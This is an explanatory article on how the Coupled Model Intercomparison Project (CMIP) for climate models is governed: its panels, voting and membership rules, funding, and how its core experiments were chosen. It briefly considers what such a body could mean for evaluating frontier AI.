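# How climate model intercomparison is governed, and what body could do the same for frontier AI evaluation

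## What CMIP is and which bodies run it

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international research project in which climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output for anyone to compare. It began in 1995 and is now in its seventh phase, CMIP7. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and runs no models of its own, draws heavily on CMIP output in its reports. More than 50 centres took part in the sixth phase, although the unpaid scientists who design the experiments have no legal power over the centres. CMIP is therefore worth studying for anyone who wants competing AI companies to test their most capable models on comparable terms.

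### Why rival centres run the same experiments

A climate model is a computer program that calculates, largely from physical laws, how temperature, wind, rain and ocean currents change over time. A coupled model joins the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice so that each affects the others. When a warmer ocean melts sea ice, for instance, the dark water underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Some models, called Earth system models, also simulate chemistry and the carbon cycle.

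Climate models cannot represent every cloud. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the design of CMIP7, gives the resolution of current models as around a quarter of a degree, or nearly 30 kilometres at the equator. Models have to approximate anything smaller, and according to CMIP's overview of the project, each model simplifies the climate in its own way. If two modelling centres publish different figures for future warming, the difference could come from how their models treat clouds, or from different assumptions about emissions or volcanic eruptions. When both centres run the same experiment with the same inputs, those assumptions no longer differ. Any remaining difference comes from the models themselves and partly from chance, since simulated weather varies from one run to the next.

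Climate models can share an error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Dunne and colleagues note that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range that the CMIP6 models simulate, or outside it. A single centre that found this mismatch could have attributed it to a fault in its own model, and a common archive was needed to show that the problem occurs across the field.

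Each modelling centre learns where its model differs from the others, and researchers without a supercomputer can study the output of all of them. But Dunne and colleagues concede that the people who build and run the models make most of the investment, while those who analyse the results in later papers get the credit.

### What one centre does in a phase

A centre's work in CMIP7 starts with the forcing datasets, the common inputs that drive every model, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, changes in sunlight and volcanic aerosols. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* that the historical inputs now run from 1850 to the end of 2021, while those for CMIP6 stopped at 2014. CMIP recommends that all centres use the same datasets.

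The centre also needs a version of its model that is fit to run, and preparing one can take a year or more. Germany's weather service coordinates the country's contribution with six partners, according to an announcement at the project's start by DKRZ (2025), the German climate computing centre. DKRZ's *CAP7*, a progress report covering the twelve months to October 2025, shows that the German team was still tuning one of its three models, adjusting uncertain settings until the simulated climate resembles the real one. Tuning had taken most of the project's computing time but hardly any of its storage, which is needed for the simulations that come afterwards.

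The centre then runs the experiments. A small core is compulsory for every participating model: the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate) and a simulation of the historical period. CMIP recommends, but does not require, the experiments of the Assessment Fast Track, a subset to be run early so that the results are ready for the next climate assessments. A centre can also join any of about 40 specialised intercomparisons, which have their own committees and cover subjects such as sea ice during the periods between ice ages or the effect of one greenhouse gas at a time.

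Raw model output is of little use to outsiders, so in the last stage the centre standardises and publishes it. The centre selects variables from a shared list known as the data request, writes them to files in a common format with common names, supplies a standard description of its model and runs quality checks on the files. It publishes them through the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a partnership of centres whose linked data servers let researchers anywhere search and download the archive. A new open-access tool, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, then compares the output with climate observations. CMIP's leaders recommended that centres publish most of their fast-track data by the end of 2026, in time for the IPCC's authors, though governments had not yet agreed when the IPCC's reports would appear.

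### From 18 models to CMIP7

Model intercomparison is older than CMIP. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a review of the project's history, traces it back four decades. The Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM), a committee of climate modellers, set up CMIP in 1995 to find out why models disagreed even when given identical inputs. The first two phases covered 18 models and two experiments. One experiment kept conditions as they were before industrialisation, and the other raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 80 years, slightly more than doubling it. The few participants knew one another and settled questions about data by mutual agreement.

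That way of working ended as CMIP grew. CMIP3, in 2005 and 2006, had 25 models and 12 experiments, and the next two large phases, CMIP5 and CMIP6, were each bigger than the last. CMIP6 produced an archive of more than 14 million gigabytes. CMIP7's may be smaller, as Dingley and colleagues expected in May 2026 that more than 30 centres would contribute over five million gigabytes. The first CMIP7 simulations had begun by April 2026, when CMIP's leaders expected the first data in May or June.

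### The chain of authority

CMIP sits several levels down in the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP). Three organisations sponsor WCRP: the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission and the International Science Council, a global network of scientific bodies. The sponsors do not design experiments, but WMO has a practical veto over private money. No WCRP activity may engage with a company or philanthropic foundation until WMO has checked the risk to its reputation, according to WCRP's (2026) report on the April session of its governing committee.

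That committee is the Joint Scientific Committee (JSC), which WCRP defines as its highest-level committee. A recommendation from any group below it has no status within WCRP, or with the sponsors, until the JSC approves it. At the April session the JSC approved some nominations for posts in WCRP's projects, held others back because too few candidates came from the Global South, and settled the budget for 2027. It had little money to distribute because WCRP had lost its US grant and other contributors, including WMO, had cut back. The large sums in climate modelling come from the national funders who pay for the centres, the data servers and the teams that prepare the forcing datasets. The JSC can therefore refuse to approve a plan for CMIP, but it does not have the money to pay centres to take part.

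Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO), one of WCRP's six core projects, sits below the JSC and coordinates work on models and on the observations used to test them. Its Scientific Steering Group has the final say on who joins the data infrastructure panel, and in July 2026 the group was recruiting another panel to govern the Rapid Evaluation Framework, as CMIP's *Open call for new panel to govern the Climate* (2026) shows.

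WGCM founded CMIP. In a March 2025 notice, CMIP (2025) described WGCM as "the decision-making body", while the CMIP Panel makes recommendations and proposals. WGCM also gave final approval to new Panel members.

The CMIP Panel nonetheless does most of the scientific steering. It designs the core experiments, works with the leaders of the satellite projects to fit their experiments around that core, and has traditionally found the experts who prepare the forcing datasets. Its partner, the infrastructure panel (WIP), is responsible for file formats, variable names, version labels, model descriptions and the rules for publishing data. These shared standards matter because an analyst can compare 50 models with one piece of software only if every centre has followed the same specification. WIP also reviews the specifications that satellite projects draw up, to keep them consistent with the rest.

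Two further bodies support the panels. One is the CMIP International Project Office, which opened in March 2022, has paid staff and is hosted by the European Space Agency at its site in Oxfordshire, according to ESA's *What is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project?* The office organises meetings, collects applications for vacant seats and issues official publications, but it has no vote on the science. CMIP had existed for 27 years when the office opened, so such a project can clearly start without permanent staff, though the panels now rely heavily on the office.

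Task teams do much of the detailed preparation, and the panels decide whether to adopt what they propose. A panel creates a team for a defined job and closes it when the job is finished. The data citation team, for example, delivered its recommendations on how to credit the producers of CMIP data and closed in March 2024. In March 2025, six teams were working on different parts of the design of CMIP7.

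### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

Parts of this chain have changed recently, and CMIP's web pages are inconsistent about the current arrangement. The clearest change is to the infrastructure panel. WGCM's annual meeting set it up in October 2013 with the unanimous support of the modelling groups, and CMIP's *WIP Terms of Reference* (2024) still called it the WGCM Infrastructure Panel. It was under WGCM in March 2025 but had become a subcommittee of ESMO by 24 July, the date of CMIP's *Open call for WIP Stakeholder Panel members* (2025). The terms of reference that WCRP (2025) published in October call it the WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel, which keeps the initials WIP. CMIP's general governance page still shows the earlier arrangement, but its page for the panel, *WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, matches the new terms.

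The move transferred approval of new panel members from WGCM, which held it under the 2024 rules, to ESMO's steering group, as CMIP's *Open call for new WIP members* (2025) sets out. The move also suits the panel because its standards serve WCRP projects besides CMIP.

The CMIP Panel's position is less clear. The terms of reference in CMIP (2024), published that September, make it a panel of WGCM, and the chain described above follows them. But CMIP's current overview places both panels under ESMO's direction. WCRP's *Earth System Modelling & Observations*, ESMO's presentation to the JSC in April 2026, lists CMIP and WGCM together among ESMO's activities, without indicating that either reports to the other. The newer documents probably describe current practice, in which case WGCM has lost, or is losing, its role as the deciding body for CMIP.

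WGCM's older terms of reference, which WCRP keeps online, put the organisation of model intercomparisons at the centre of its mission and list oversight of CMIP6 among its activities. ESMO relaunched the group in 2026 with new members and a different emphasis. WCRP's call for further applicants, open until June, described a group that concentrates on building, tuning and evaluating coupled models. The group still promotes coordinated experiments, but the call does not mention CMIP. A workshop on tuning will follow in November 2027.

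The relaunched group works partly through a new forum, "Frontiers in Earth System Modelling", where modelling centres can discuss model development with one another and with users. It opened in March 2026 at a CMIP workshop in Kyoto that more than 430 people attended in person. About 40 attendees joined the opening session, according to DKRZ (2026), and the forum should meet once a year. It has no announced power over CMIP's experiments.

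In *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, a presentation to the JSC, CMIP Panel co-chair Dunne (2026) described plans to extend the historical inputs every year and develop a five-year cycle of projections. He asked whether WCRP's structure could support such a regular service. He also noted that neither WCRP nor CMIP has a formal agreement with ESGF, the partnership that distributes all the data. The JSC told its secretariat to start work on a possible memorandum of understanding.

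### What frontier AI evaluation is

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models for their abilities, for dangerous behaviour and for the strength of their safeguards. An evaluator may give a model long programming tasks, check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. The companies that develop the models do much of this testing themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profit evaluators such as METR also run tests, but they depend on the companies for access to models that are not yet public. University groups and firms add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score also depends on the instructions, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the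 computing time. Two evaluators can therefore give the same model the same test and report different results, much as two climate centres could once publish different figures for warming because they had started from different inputs. Climate modelling now has a committee that fixes the core experiments for every participating centre, but frontier AI has no committee that does this for every developer.

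## Who sits on the panels and how they decide

Two panels of unpaid scientists steer CMIP. The CMIP Panel has up to eight core members, including two co-chairs, and this core group settles the panel's proposals before WGCM approves them. On CMIP's list from March 2025, the co-chairs are John Dunne of GFDL, a modelling laboratory of the US agency NOAA, and Helene Hewitt of the UK's Met Office. One other core member works for a modelling centre, IPSL in France. The other five work at universities and research institutes in Australia, Benin, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

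Eighteen more people form an extended panel. They include leaders of the task teams and representatives of related projects, such as ScenarioMIP, which designs the future emissions scenarios. WGCM approved this arrangement in March 2023, as Dingley, O'Rourke and Turner report in *CMIP Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). It also added a second co-chair, partly so that the Panel would no longer depend on one person.

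The infrastructure panel has closer ties to the institutions it coordinates. Of its 12 members in 2023, three worked for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and three for DKRZ, both of which store and distribute CMIP data. Two more came from the British and Canadian modelling centres.

### The written rules

WGCM and both panels have public terms of reference, although critics charged during a 2026 dispute over emissions scenarios that CMIP lacks published rules. WCRP's *Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM) Terms of Reference* (2025) has almost the same description as the terms for the CMIP Panel (September 2024) and the infrastructure panel (October 2025). According to these descriptions, each document complies with WCRP's membership guidelines and gives volunteers "transparent, accountable, and effective procedures".

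The similarity probably comes from a template that ESMO issued for its groups. In the infrastructure panel's rules of October 2024, which CMIP published, several clauses still have the word "Body" in brackets where the panel's name belongs. WGCM and the CMIP Panel therefore probably follow similar procedures, though either may have changed the template. The procedures described here for voting, conflicts of interest and removal are the infrastructure panel's from 2024.

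WCRP (2022) applies its membership guidelines only to each project's top steering committee, and encourages those committees to adopt them for the panels below. In the *Update report for the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee* (2025), CMIP's leaders asked for more consistent and detailed guidance for the many panels and task teams below the top level.

### How members get a seat

Both panels fill ordinary vacancies through open calls. When the CMIP Panel had two core seats to fill in 2024, CMIP invited candidates only from countries not yet represented on the Panel. *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024* (Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 40 people applied. The existing core members drew up the shortlist, and WGCM made the final decision. The seats went to Frédéric Bonou, who works in Benin, and Tereza Cavazos, who works in Mexico.

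WGCM filled the top post differently in 2022, when its co-chairs proposed Hewitt and its members accepted her at their annual meeting. The infrastructure panel's 2024 rules are more demanding because they require an open call even for a co-chair's post. The whole panel ranks up to three candidates for co-chair, and WGCM's co-chairs either accept the order or propose another until the two sides agree. For an ordinary seat, the panel's co-chairs rank the candidates and one WGCM member, the liaison, checks the ranking. Those involved can refer a disagreement upward for arbitration.

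The infrastructure panel's procedure had become more elaborate by December 2025, when CMIP advertised for new members. Reviewers first read the applications blind, without photographs, personal details or publication lists. They then consider the full shortlisted applications, and the co-chairs rank the candidates. A line manager must confirm support for each candidate before the list goes to ESMO's steering group. Reviewers must disclose any conflict of interest over a shortlisted candidate. They may still score that candidate, but the organisers can disregard the score.

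Blind review should help applicants from less famous institutions, but the line manager's role can keep good candidates off the panel if their employers will not release them for unpaid work. Voting members must also have an employer, which excludes retired and freelance experts. In April 2026 ESMO asked the JSC what to do about steering group members who have no affiliation or work for private companies. The JSC promised guidance that would require such members to be active scientists and declare any conflicts (WCRP, 2026).

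### Consensus, votes and silence

Both panels decide by consensus. If the infrastructure panel cannot reach one, its 2024 rules call for "a 2/3 majority vote with 75% quorum of Voting Members". Ex-officio members, who hold their seats because of a post elsewhere, such as co-chair of the CMIP Panel, cannot vote. Neither can emeritus members, who are former members who stay on as advisers. That leaves up to six ordinary voting members and, presumably, the two co-chairs, since they belong to neither group.

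With eight voters, the quorum is six. The two-thirds majority could mean two-thirds of the votes cast or two-thirds of all voting members. On the first reading, if six members vote, four can carry a decision, which is only half of the voting membership. On the second, a decision needs six votes, because two-thirds of eight is a little over five. The first reading is more plausible, because the second would make the quorum redundant for an eight-member panel, since any decision would already need six members to vote in favour. The clause also has no rule for abstentions. If two of the six abstained and only the other four votes counted, three members could decide for the panel.

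WCRP published the panel's revised rules in October 2025, and they may have changed or clarified the voting clause. The December 2025 call still refers applicants to clauses 15 to 20 for the selection procedure, close to where it appears in the 2024 rules, so the revision may have been light. But the clause numbers don't show whether the voting clause changed.

The difference between four votes and six would matter most if the panel split over a burdensome requirement. In 2023–24, for instance, it made a basic standard description of each model mandatory, which means extra work for every participating centre.

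Another clause lets the panel treat a decision as approved if it is waiting for approval from WGCM, its parent body, and the WGCM liaison has not answered after a month and two reminders. The last reminder must warn the liaison of this and give a date. The clause prevents one busy volunteer from holding up work that dozens of centres are waiting for, but it also means that a decision can count as approved by WGCM when nobody there has looked at it. The panel does not need WGCM's approval for most decisions, and only has to report the significant ones once a year. It may seek endorsement when a decision would demand a lot of coordination or money, so the decisions approved without a reply could include some of the most expensive.

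Changes to the panel's own rules need a positive decision, first from WGCM and then from ESMO's steering group.

The two panels have shared a public log of their decisions since the 2023 reforms. It lists each proposal, the meeting at which the panel discussed it and whether the panel accepted or rejected it. The record of rejections is useful because reports and scientific papers tend to describe only the plans that went ahead. Modelling centres can also use the log to check whether a panel approved a new requirement. However, CMIP does not mention reasons, vote counts or declared interests in its description of the log.

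### Limits on service and removal

Appointments to the infrastructure panel last up to four years and can be extended twice, by two years each time. A member who becomes co-chair starts a new term, but nobody should serve for more than ten years in total unless ESMO's steering group agrees. WCRP's 2022 guidelines set nearly the same limits for its top committees.

CMIP Panel members used to serve for much longer. Gerald Meehl of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and Ronald Stouffer of GFDL joined when the panel was founded in 1995 and stayed until 2020. Meehl chaired it until 2006 and Stouffer from 2007 to 2013. Two other founding members served for 17 years. CMIP had no permanent office in that period, and it probably relied mainly on long-serving members to remember the reasons for choices made in earlier phases. The drawback was that a few people, most of them from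 large modelling centres, held their seats for much of their careers.

Three members of the infrastructure panel had served since 2014, so they reached the ten-year limit in 2024, in the middle of preparations for CMIP7. The panel proposed an extra clause to smooth the changeover, but ESMO rejected it. Under the note approving the 2024 rules, members whose terms had expired could still stay until the end of 2025 to train their successors. After that they could ask for emeritus status, which has no time limit but is reviewed every year. The panel can have up to three emeritus members at a time.

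The co-chairs can remove a member who misses two meetings in a row without excuse, breaches WCRP's code of conduct or fails to declare a conflict of interest. They must send their reasons to WGCM and to ESMO's office. The rules provide no appeal and no procedure for removing a co-chair.

### Expertise or self-regulation

CMIP's panels are much less independent of the modelling centres than they look from outside, even though no single company or government controls CMIP. On the March 2025 list, the CMIP Panel's core group has 12 people, including ex-officio and emeritus members, and seven of them work for a modelling centre or for Livermore. Of the eight with regular seats, only three do, although university scientists may also work closely with a centre's model. The leadership is more concentrated, with the four co-chairs of the two panels drawn from three employers, the Met Office and two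 US government laboratories. Before 2022, three of the CMIP Panel's four chairs had come from NCAR or GFDL.

Giving the centres' staff so much influence makes sense because they know which experiments a model can run, how much computing time these take and where the data are likely to go wrong. During CMIP6, centres complained of a long list of experiments, a data request that kept changing and late forcing datasets, and Dingley and colleagues link the resulting burden to faulty data and poor documentation. A panel without modellers would be more likely to repeat those mistakes. CMIP also cannot order a centre to do anything, so it depends on the centres finding its requests reasonable. They are more likely to do so when colleagues who face the same workload helped to write them.

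The objection is that panel members set the standards by which others will judge their employers. A centre has an interest in cheap experiments, light documentation and tests that its own model passes. These interests could influence decisions without any conspiracy, because people from similar institutions tend to agree on what is reasonable. The users of the data have a weaker position. An advisory board for climate-impact researchers has an ex-officio seat on the extended panel, but under WCRP's definitions ex-officio members do not vote.

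The rules deal with this mainly through disclosure. WCRP and the infrastructure panel both use the IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest, which covers any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Before each meeting where a decision will be made, members must check whether they have such an interest and disclose it to the co-chairs and the project office. The co-chairs must ask every member to confirm that they have done so. A member who may have a conflict needs the co-chairs' consent to take part in the activity concerned.

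It is unclear whether working for a modelling centre is itself a conflict of interest. On a strict reading it often would be. A Livermore employee who votes on standards for data servers helps decide what Livermore will have to build. But if everyone in that position stepped aside, the panel could lose its quorum and most of its knowledge. The co-chairs must therefore decide which interests are serious enough to matter, and they work for the same kind of institution themselves. The 2024 rules do not require them to publish the disclosures or their decisions.

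Other clauses are meant to separate roles. The panel selects members for their personal expertise and expects them to look beyond their own employer. Nobody may hold two voting seats within ESMO. Where possible, the leaders of the infrastructure panel's task teams do not sit on the panel, so that the same people do not both draft a proposal and approve it. The panel can set up a stakeholder panel, where modelling centres, data providers and downstream services openly represent their own interests. No clause limits how many members may come from one employer, which is how two institutions came to supply half of the infrastructure panel.

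It is somewhat reassuring that the panel made model descriptions mandatory, even though this created work for its members' own employers. The centres are also rivals, so one of them would struggle to shape an experiment to suit its own model without the others noticing. But rivalry doesn't help when all the centres want the same thing, such as less work or gentler tests. CMIP's panels can reasonably claim to be neutral between modelling centres, but they are not independent of the centres as a group.

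### Regional balance

WCRP expects at least a third of the members of its top committees to live in countries outside the World Bank's high-income group. The CMIP Panel would fall short of that standard even after its targeted call, because only two of its eight regular members, Bonou and Cavazos, live in such countries. Only one of the extended panel's 18 members, from the University of Buenos Aires, worked outside Europe, North America and Australia. The infrastructure panel had one member from outside Europe and North America in 2023, a scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

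Open calls alone have done little to correct the regional imbalance. Nearly 150 people applied to join the CMIP7 task teams in 2022. Three-quarters of the applicants worked in Europe or North America, as did three-quarters of those accepted, so the imbalance arose before selection. Women made up 28% of applicants and 33% of those accepted. The CMIP Panel's 2024 call avoided the problem by restricting who could apply. It drew about 40 applications, which suggests that CMIP can find qualified candidates when it looks for them.

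The imbalance extends to the rest of WCRP, where scientists from the Global South have historically held few leading posts, according to WCRP (2025). A task team is studying the barriers they face and should make its recommendations to the JSC in 2027. One barrier is probably that the work is unpaid, since institutions with large budgets can more easily spare staff for it.

### Who pays for the office and the volunteers

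The CMIP Panel typically meets for two hours every month or two, and the infrastructure panel for an hour every two weeks. Between meetings, members write guidance, attend workshops and support the task teams. CMIP may pay for travel in some cases but never for time, so in practice members do the work on their employers' time or in their evenings. In *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026), Dunne said the project was "way more effort than anyone could do in their spare time".

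The project office depends on different funders. The European Space Agency hosts the office, pays the contractor HE Space Operations to staff it, and funds some of the forcing datasets. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, lends the office a quarter-time liaison officer. The US Department of Energy pays for a large part of the data network and shares the cost of the Rapid Evaluation Framework with the European Space Agency.

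Losing the US grant cost WCRP almost half the income it had hoped for. *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*, a WCRP presentation to the JSC in May 2025, forecast 950,000 Swiss francs for 2026 if every contributor paid in full, including 457,000 from the US Global Change Research Program. Without that grant, and with less from WMO, income would fall to 381,000 francs. WCRP budgeted for this worse case and allocated 65,000 of the 125,000 francs requested for all of ESMO's groups, including CMIP.

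CMIP can survive a cut of that size because most of its resources never came from WCRP. It is more vulnerable to cuts at the institutions that employ its volunteers and run the models. NOAA, which employs Dunne, lost more than 2,000 staff in 2025, including modellers who would have helped with the CMIP7 simulations. In December 2025, the White House announced plans to dismantle NCAR. Dunne did have approval from the Trump administration to attend CMIP's workshop in Kyoto.

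A government can therefore weaken CMIP's leadership without a vote on either panel, by refusing a member's trip or cutting a member's job. Conflict-of-interest rules don't prevent this, because they cover a member's objectivity, not an employer's control over the member's time. The planned yearly updates would make CMIP more dependent on these employers. A presentation hosted by ESA lists "dedicated staff and resources (not in kind)" among the needs of such a service. For now, continuity depends partly on individuals. Paul Durack, the infrastructure panel's co-chair in 2025, has left Livermore for a government department in Western Australia but was still helping to oversee CMIP in March 2026.

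## How the core experiments are chosen

Choosing the compulsory core experiments is probably the panels' most important scientific decision. CMIP6 had five. Four formed the DECK, which should change as little as possible between phases. The fifth, the historical simulation, stayed outside the DECK because its input data change with every phase. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) describes all five and explains why they are required.

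### What each experiment reveals

The AMIP run, named after the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, leaves out the ocean model. The centre instead gives its atmosphere and land models the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2014. If the simulated monsoon is still too weak, the fault almost certainly lies in the atmosphere, the land or the exchange between them, because the ocean conditions are right.

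The pre-industrial control uses the full coupled model and holds greenhouse gases, land use and sunlight constant at 1850 conditions for a recommended 500 years. Since nothing outside the climate system changes, any variation in temperature is either natural variability generated by the model or drift, the slow movement of a model that has not fully settled. The other coupled experiments branch off from the control, and researchers subtract its drift from their results, so the control must run for at least as long as any experiment they compare with it. Treating the 1850 climate as stable is a simplification, because greenhouse gases had already added about 0.25 watts per square metre of heating by then.

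Two experiments change only carbon dioxide (CO2). In one, the concentration rises by 1% a year for 150 years. It doubles after about 70 years, and the warming at that point, called the transient climate response, depends partly on how fast the ocean takes up heat. If the model includes a carbon cycle, researchers can also use this experiment to calculate the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, which they need to estimate carbon budgets. In the other experiment, the modelling centre quadruples the CO2 concentration immediately and holds it there for 150 years. The change is unrealistic, but its size makes the model's response easy to distinguish from natural variability.

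The historical simulation runs from 1850 to 2014 with changing greenhouse gases, aerosols, land use, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Researchers can compare it with the measured record and use it, together with the control, to work out what caused past warming. But a model that warms too much in response to CO2 can still match the record if its aerosols also cool too much. The simpler CO2 experiments help expose such compensating errors.

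At their minimum lengths, the five experiments add up to about 1,000 simulated years.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. The deep ocean takes thousands of years to adjust, so running a model until it settles is rarely practical. Researchers can instead estimate the sensitivity from 150 years of the quadrupling run, using a method that Eyring and colleagues credit to Gregory and colleagues (2004).

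For each simulated year, the researcher needs two numbers. T is the warming compared with the control run. N is the energy imbalance, meaning the energy the planet absorbs minus the energy it loses to space, in watts per square metre. Just after the quadrupling, N is large because the extra CO2 traps heat and the surface has not yet warmed. As the surface warms, the planet loses more energy to space and N shrinks. The points fall roughly on a straight line:

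N = F − λT

F is the forcing, the imbalance that the extra CO2 causes before any warming. λ is the additional energy the planet loses for each degree of warming.

Suppose the fitted line passes through an imbalance of 5.0 at 2.4 degrees of warming and 2.0 at 5.4 degrees. The imbalance falls by 3.0 as the temperature rises by 3.0, so λ is 1.0. Extending the line back to zero warming gives F = 7.4. Warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ = 7.4 degrees. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each adds roughly the same forcing, so the estimate for one doubling is 3.7 degrees.

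Suppose a second centre finds the same F but a λ of 1.48. Its model levels off at 5.0 degrees, or 2.5 for one doubling. Both centres made the same change to CO2 and ran the model for the same time, so the gap of 1.2 degrees comes from the models, specifically from λ, which depends on feedbacks such as the response of clouds. If the second centre had doubled CO2 instead, or stopped after 50 years, nobody could say how much of the gap was due to the set-up.

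The estimates are comparable but may not be accurate. According to CMIP's *Consultation* (2023), which invited comments on early plans for CMIP7, feedbacks and sensitivity can be quite different under doubled and quadrupled CO2, so halving the result from a quadrupling can mislead. The points can also bend away from a straight line over the centuries. Dunne and colleagues therefore recommend extending the run to 300 years in CMIP7. A fixed experiment lets researchers rank models by sensitivity, but it can't remove an error that the method introduces into every estimate.

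### How CMIP6 settled its core

The process took about two years. It began with a community survey in the summer of 2013, followed by a workshop in Aspen and WGCM's annual meeting, according to *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6)*, a presentation by the Panel and WGCM's co-chairs (Eyring, Meehl and colleagues, 2015). The Panel published a proposal in 2014 and took comments until September.

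The 2013 WGCM meeting proposed six experiments for the DECK: the four that were kept, a simulation of the twentieth century, and a future projection under RCP8.5, an existing high-emissions scenario. The last two caused most of the argument when WGCM met again in October 2014 in Grainau, Germany, according to WCRP's *Report of the eighteen session of the Working Group on Coupled Modeling* (2015).

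Some members insisted that the DECK should contain both a historical and a future run. Several institutions also have a duty to deliver projections, which was a practical reason for including one. Other members objected that both runs depend on input data that CMIP revises in every phase, so the runs could not stay constant. A single projection might also become the reference scenario by default, and some centres might be unable to run all six experiments.

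Under the compromise, the four stable experiments became the entry requirement for CMIP in general, and the historical simulation became an additional requirement for CMIP6. Those who wanted a historical run got nearly everything they had asked for, since every centre still had to do it. The projections went to ScenarioMIP, where participation is voluntary, so those who wanted a compulsory projection did not get one.

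Participants at the meeting also considered running the ocean model alone and the land model alone, as AMIP does with the atmosphere model. They left these runs out because not every centre was used to doing them, but named them as candidates for later phases.

WGCM and the Panel worked out this arrangement among themselves on the first day and then spent two days discussing it with about 20 modelling groups. The organisers asked each group for its view of every DECK experiment. The groups broadly agreed with the structure and raised practical questions, such as whether to replace the single 150-year quadrupling run with several shorter ones. The single run stayed in the design. The Panel's five members and WGCM's two co-chairs then wrote the design paper, which appeared in May 2016.

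That paper gives four criteria for a DECK experiment. The experiment should provide continuity between phases, change as little as possible, be well established and part of the centres' normal development work, and be largely independent of the inputs and scientific aims of any one phase. The criterion about normal work makes a compulsory core acceptable to centres that CMIP cannot compel. Canada's modelling centre, for example, told the Grainau meeting that it already ran its own version of the DECK whenever it developed a new model.

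### What continuity is worth and what it costs

Three of the four DECK experiments were part of CMIP before its fifth phase, and the 1% run dates back to the second. Researchers can therefore compare a new model with its predecessors under the same conditions. If a centre's estimate of sensitivity rises from 3.7 to 4.5 degrees between phases, they can look for the cause in the model, because the experiment has not changed. They can also combine models from different phases in one study, and data users showed growing interest in this during the consultation before CMIP6.

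Stability also helps the centres plan. Some had complained that CMIP's deadlines were distorting model development. Because the core is permanent, a centre can run the DECK when its model is ready, without waiting for the next phase.

The main drawback is that known weaknesses take a long time to fix. In CMIP5, researchers lacked careful measurements of the forcing each model produced from the same inputs. Two models given identical CO2 and aerosols can calculate different amounts of heating, so without those measurements it was hard to tell why their warming differed. The CMIP6 design paper called this an important gap and strongly encouraged centres to run a few additional experiments to close it, but these did not become compulsory until CMIP7.

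A uniform core also suits some models badly. Modelling groups at Grainau said the DECK was difficult to run at high resolution, because each simulated year takes so much computing time. A Japanese team with a global model detailed enough to simulate cloud systems directly could not run the DECK at all. CMIP allows exceptions, but each one leaves researchers with less information about how the exempted model compares with the others.

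### What CMIP7 added

Planning for the next core experiments began with a similar survey. WCRP's *WGCM23 action list* scheduled the survey for March 2021 and suggested asking whether CMIP should separate model development, scientific experiments and services such as projections. The CMIP Panel's core members confirmed the new DECK in September 2023. The table compares the new DECK with the CMIP6 core, using the final experiment lengths from Dunne and colleagues.

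| Experiment | CMIP6 | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | 1979–2014 | 1979–2021 |
| Pre-industrial control | 500 years | 400 years or more |
| Quadrupled CO2 | 150 years | 300 years recommended |
| 1% yearly CO2 rise | 150 years | 150 years |
| Historical simulation | 1850–2014, compulsory but outside the DECK | 1850–2021, part of the DECK |
| Three forcing runs | Encouraged | Compulsory, 30 years each |

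The historical simulation moved into the DECK because it was already compulsory, so the move added no work. But it weakens the CMIP6 criterion that a DECK experiment should not depend on the inputs of one phase. The objection from 2014 still applies, because a CMIP7 historical run uses different input data from a CMIP6 one, and researchers who compare the two must allow for the difference.

The three forcing runs are the main addition. They use only the atmosphere model and fix the sea surface at its pre-industrial temperature. One is a baseline, one uses the human influences of 2021, and one quadruples CO2. Because the ocean surface cannot warm, T stays close to zero and N stays close to F. Researchers can therefore measure F directly, whereas the regression estimates F and λ from the same line, so an error in one affects the other. CMIP justified the addition by saying that the runs are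 well tested and need very little computing. They add 90 years of atmosphere-only simulation to a core of about 1,000 years, most of which uses the full model.

CMIP7 also gives a larger role to simulations driven by CO2 emissions. Traditionally a centre prescribes the concentration of CO2 in the air. In an emissions-driven run it prescribes the emissions, and the model calculates how much CO2 the land and ocean absorb. Centres can now run the historical simulation either way, or both. Emissions-driven runs test more of the model but make comparison harder. In CMIP6, they ended in 2014 with CO2 concentrations between 15 parts per million too low and 20 too high, according to Dunne and colleagues. Two centres' historical runs may therefore differ because of the amount of CO2 in their simulated atmospheres. The quadrupling and 1% runs avoid this problem because every centre must still prescribe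 the concentration.

The Panel rejected or postponed several other proposals for reasons given in its consultation documents. One proposal was a separate, emissions-driven core for Earth system models. Members worried that many of these models did not yet have a stable control run, and wanted more tests. The Panel reconsidered the proposal and confirmed its decision, as CMIP's *Consultation* (2024) reports, but put related experiments into the Assessment Fast Track. It also refused to create a lighter DECK for high-resolution models. The Panel again left out the ocean-only and land-only runs, which had been candidates since 2014. The ocean run no longer had a source of input data and needed a new protocol, and the land run was also changing datasets.

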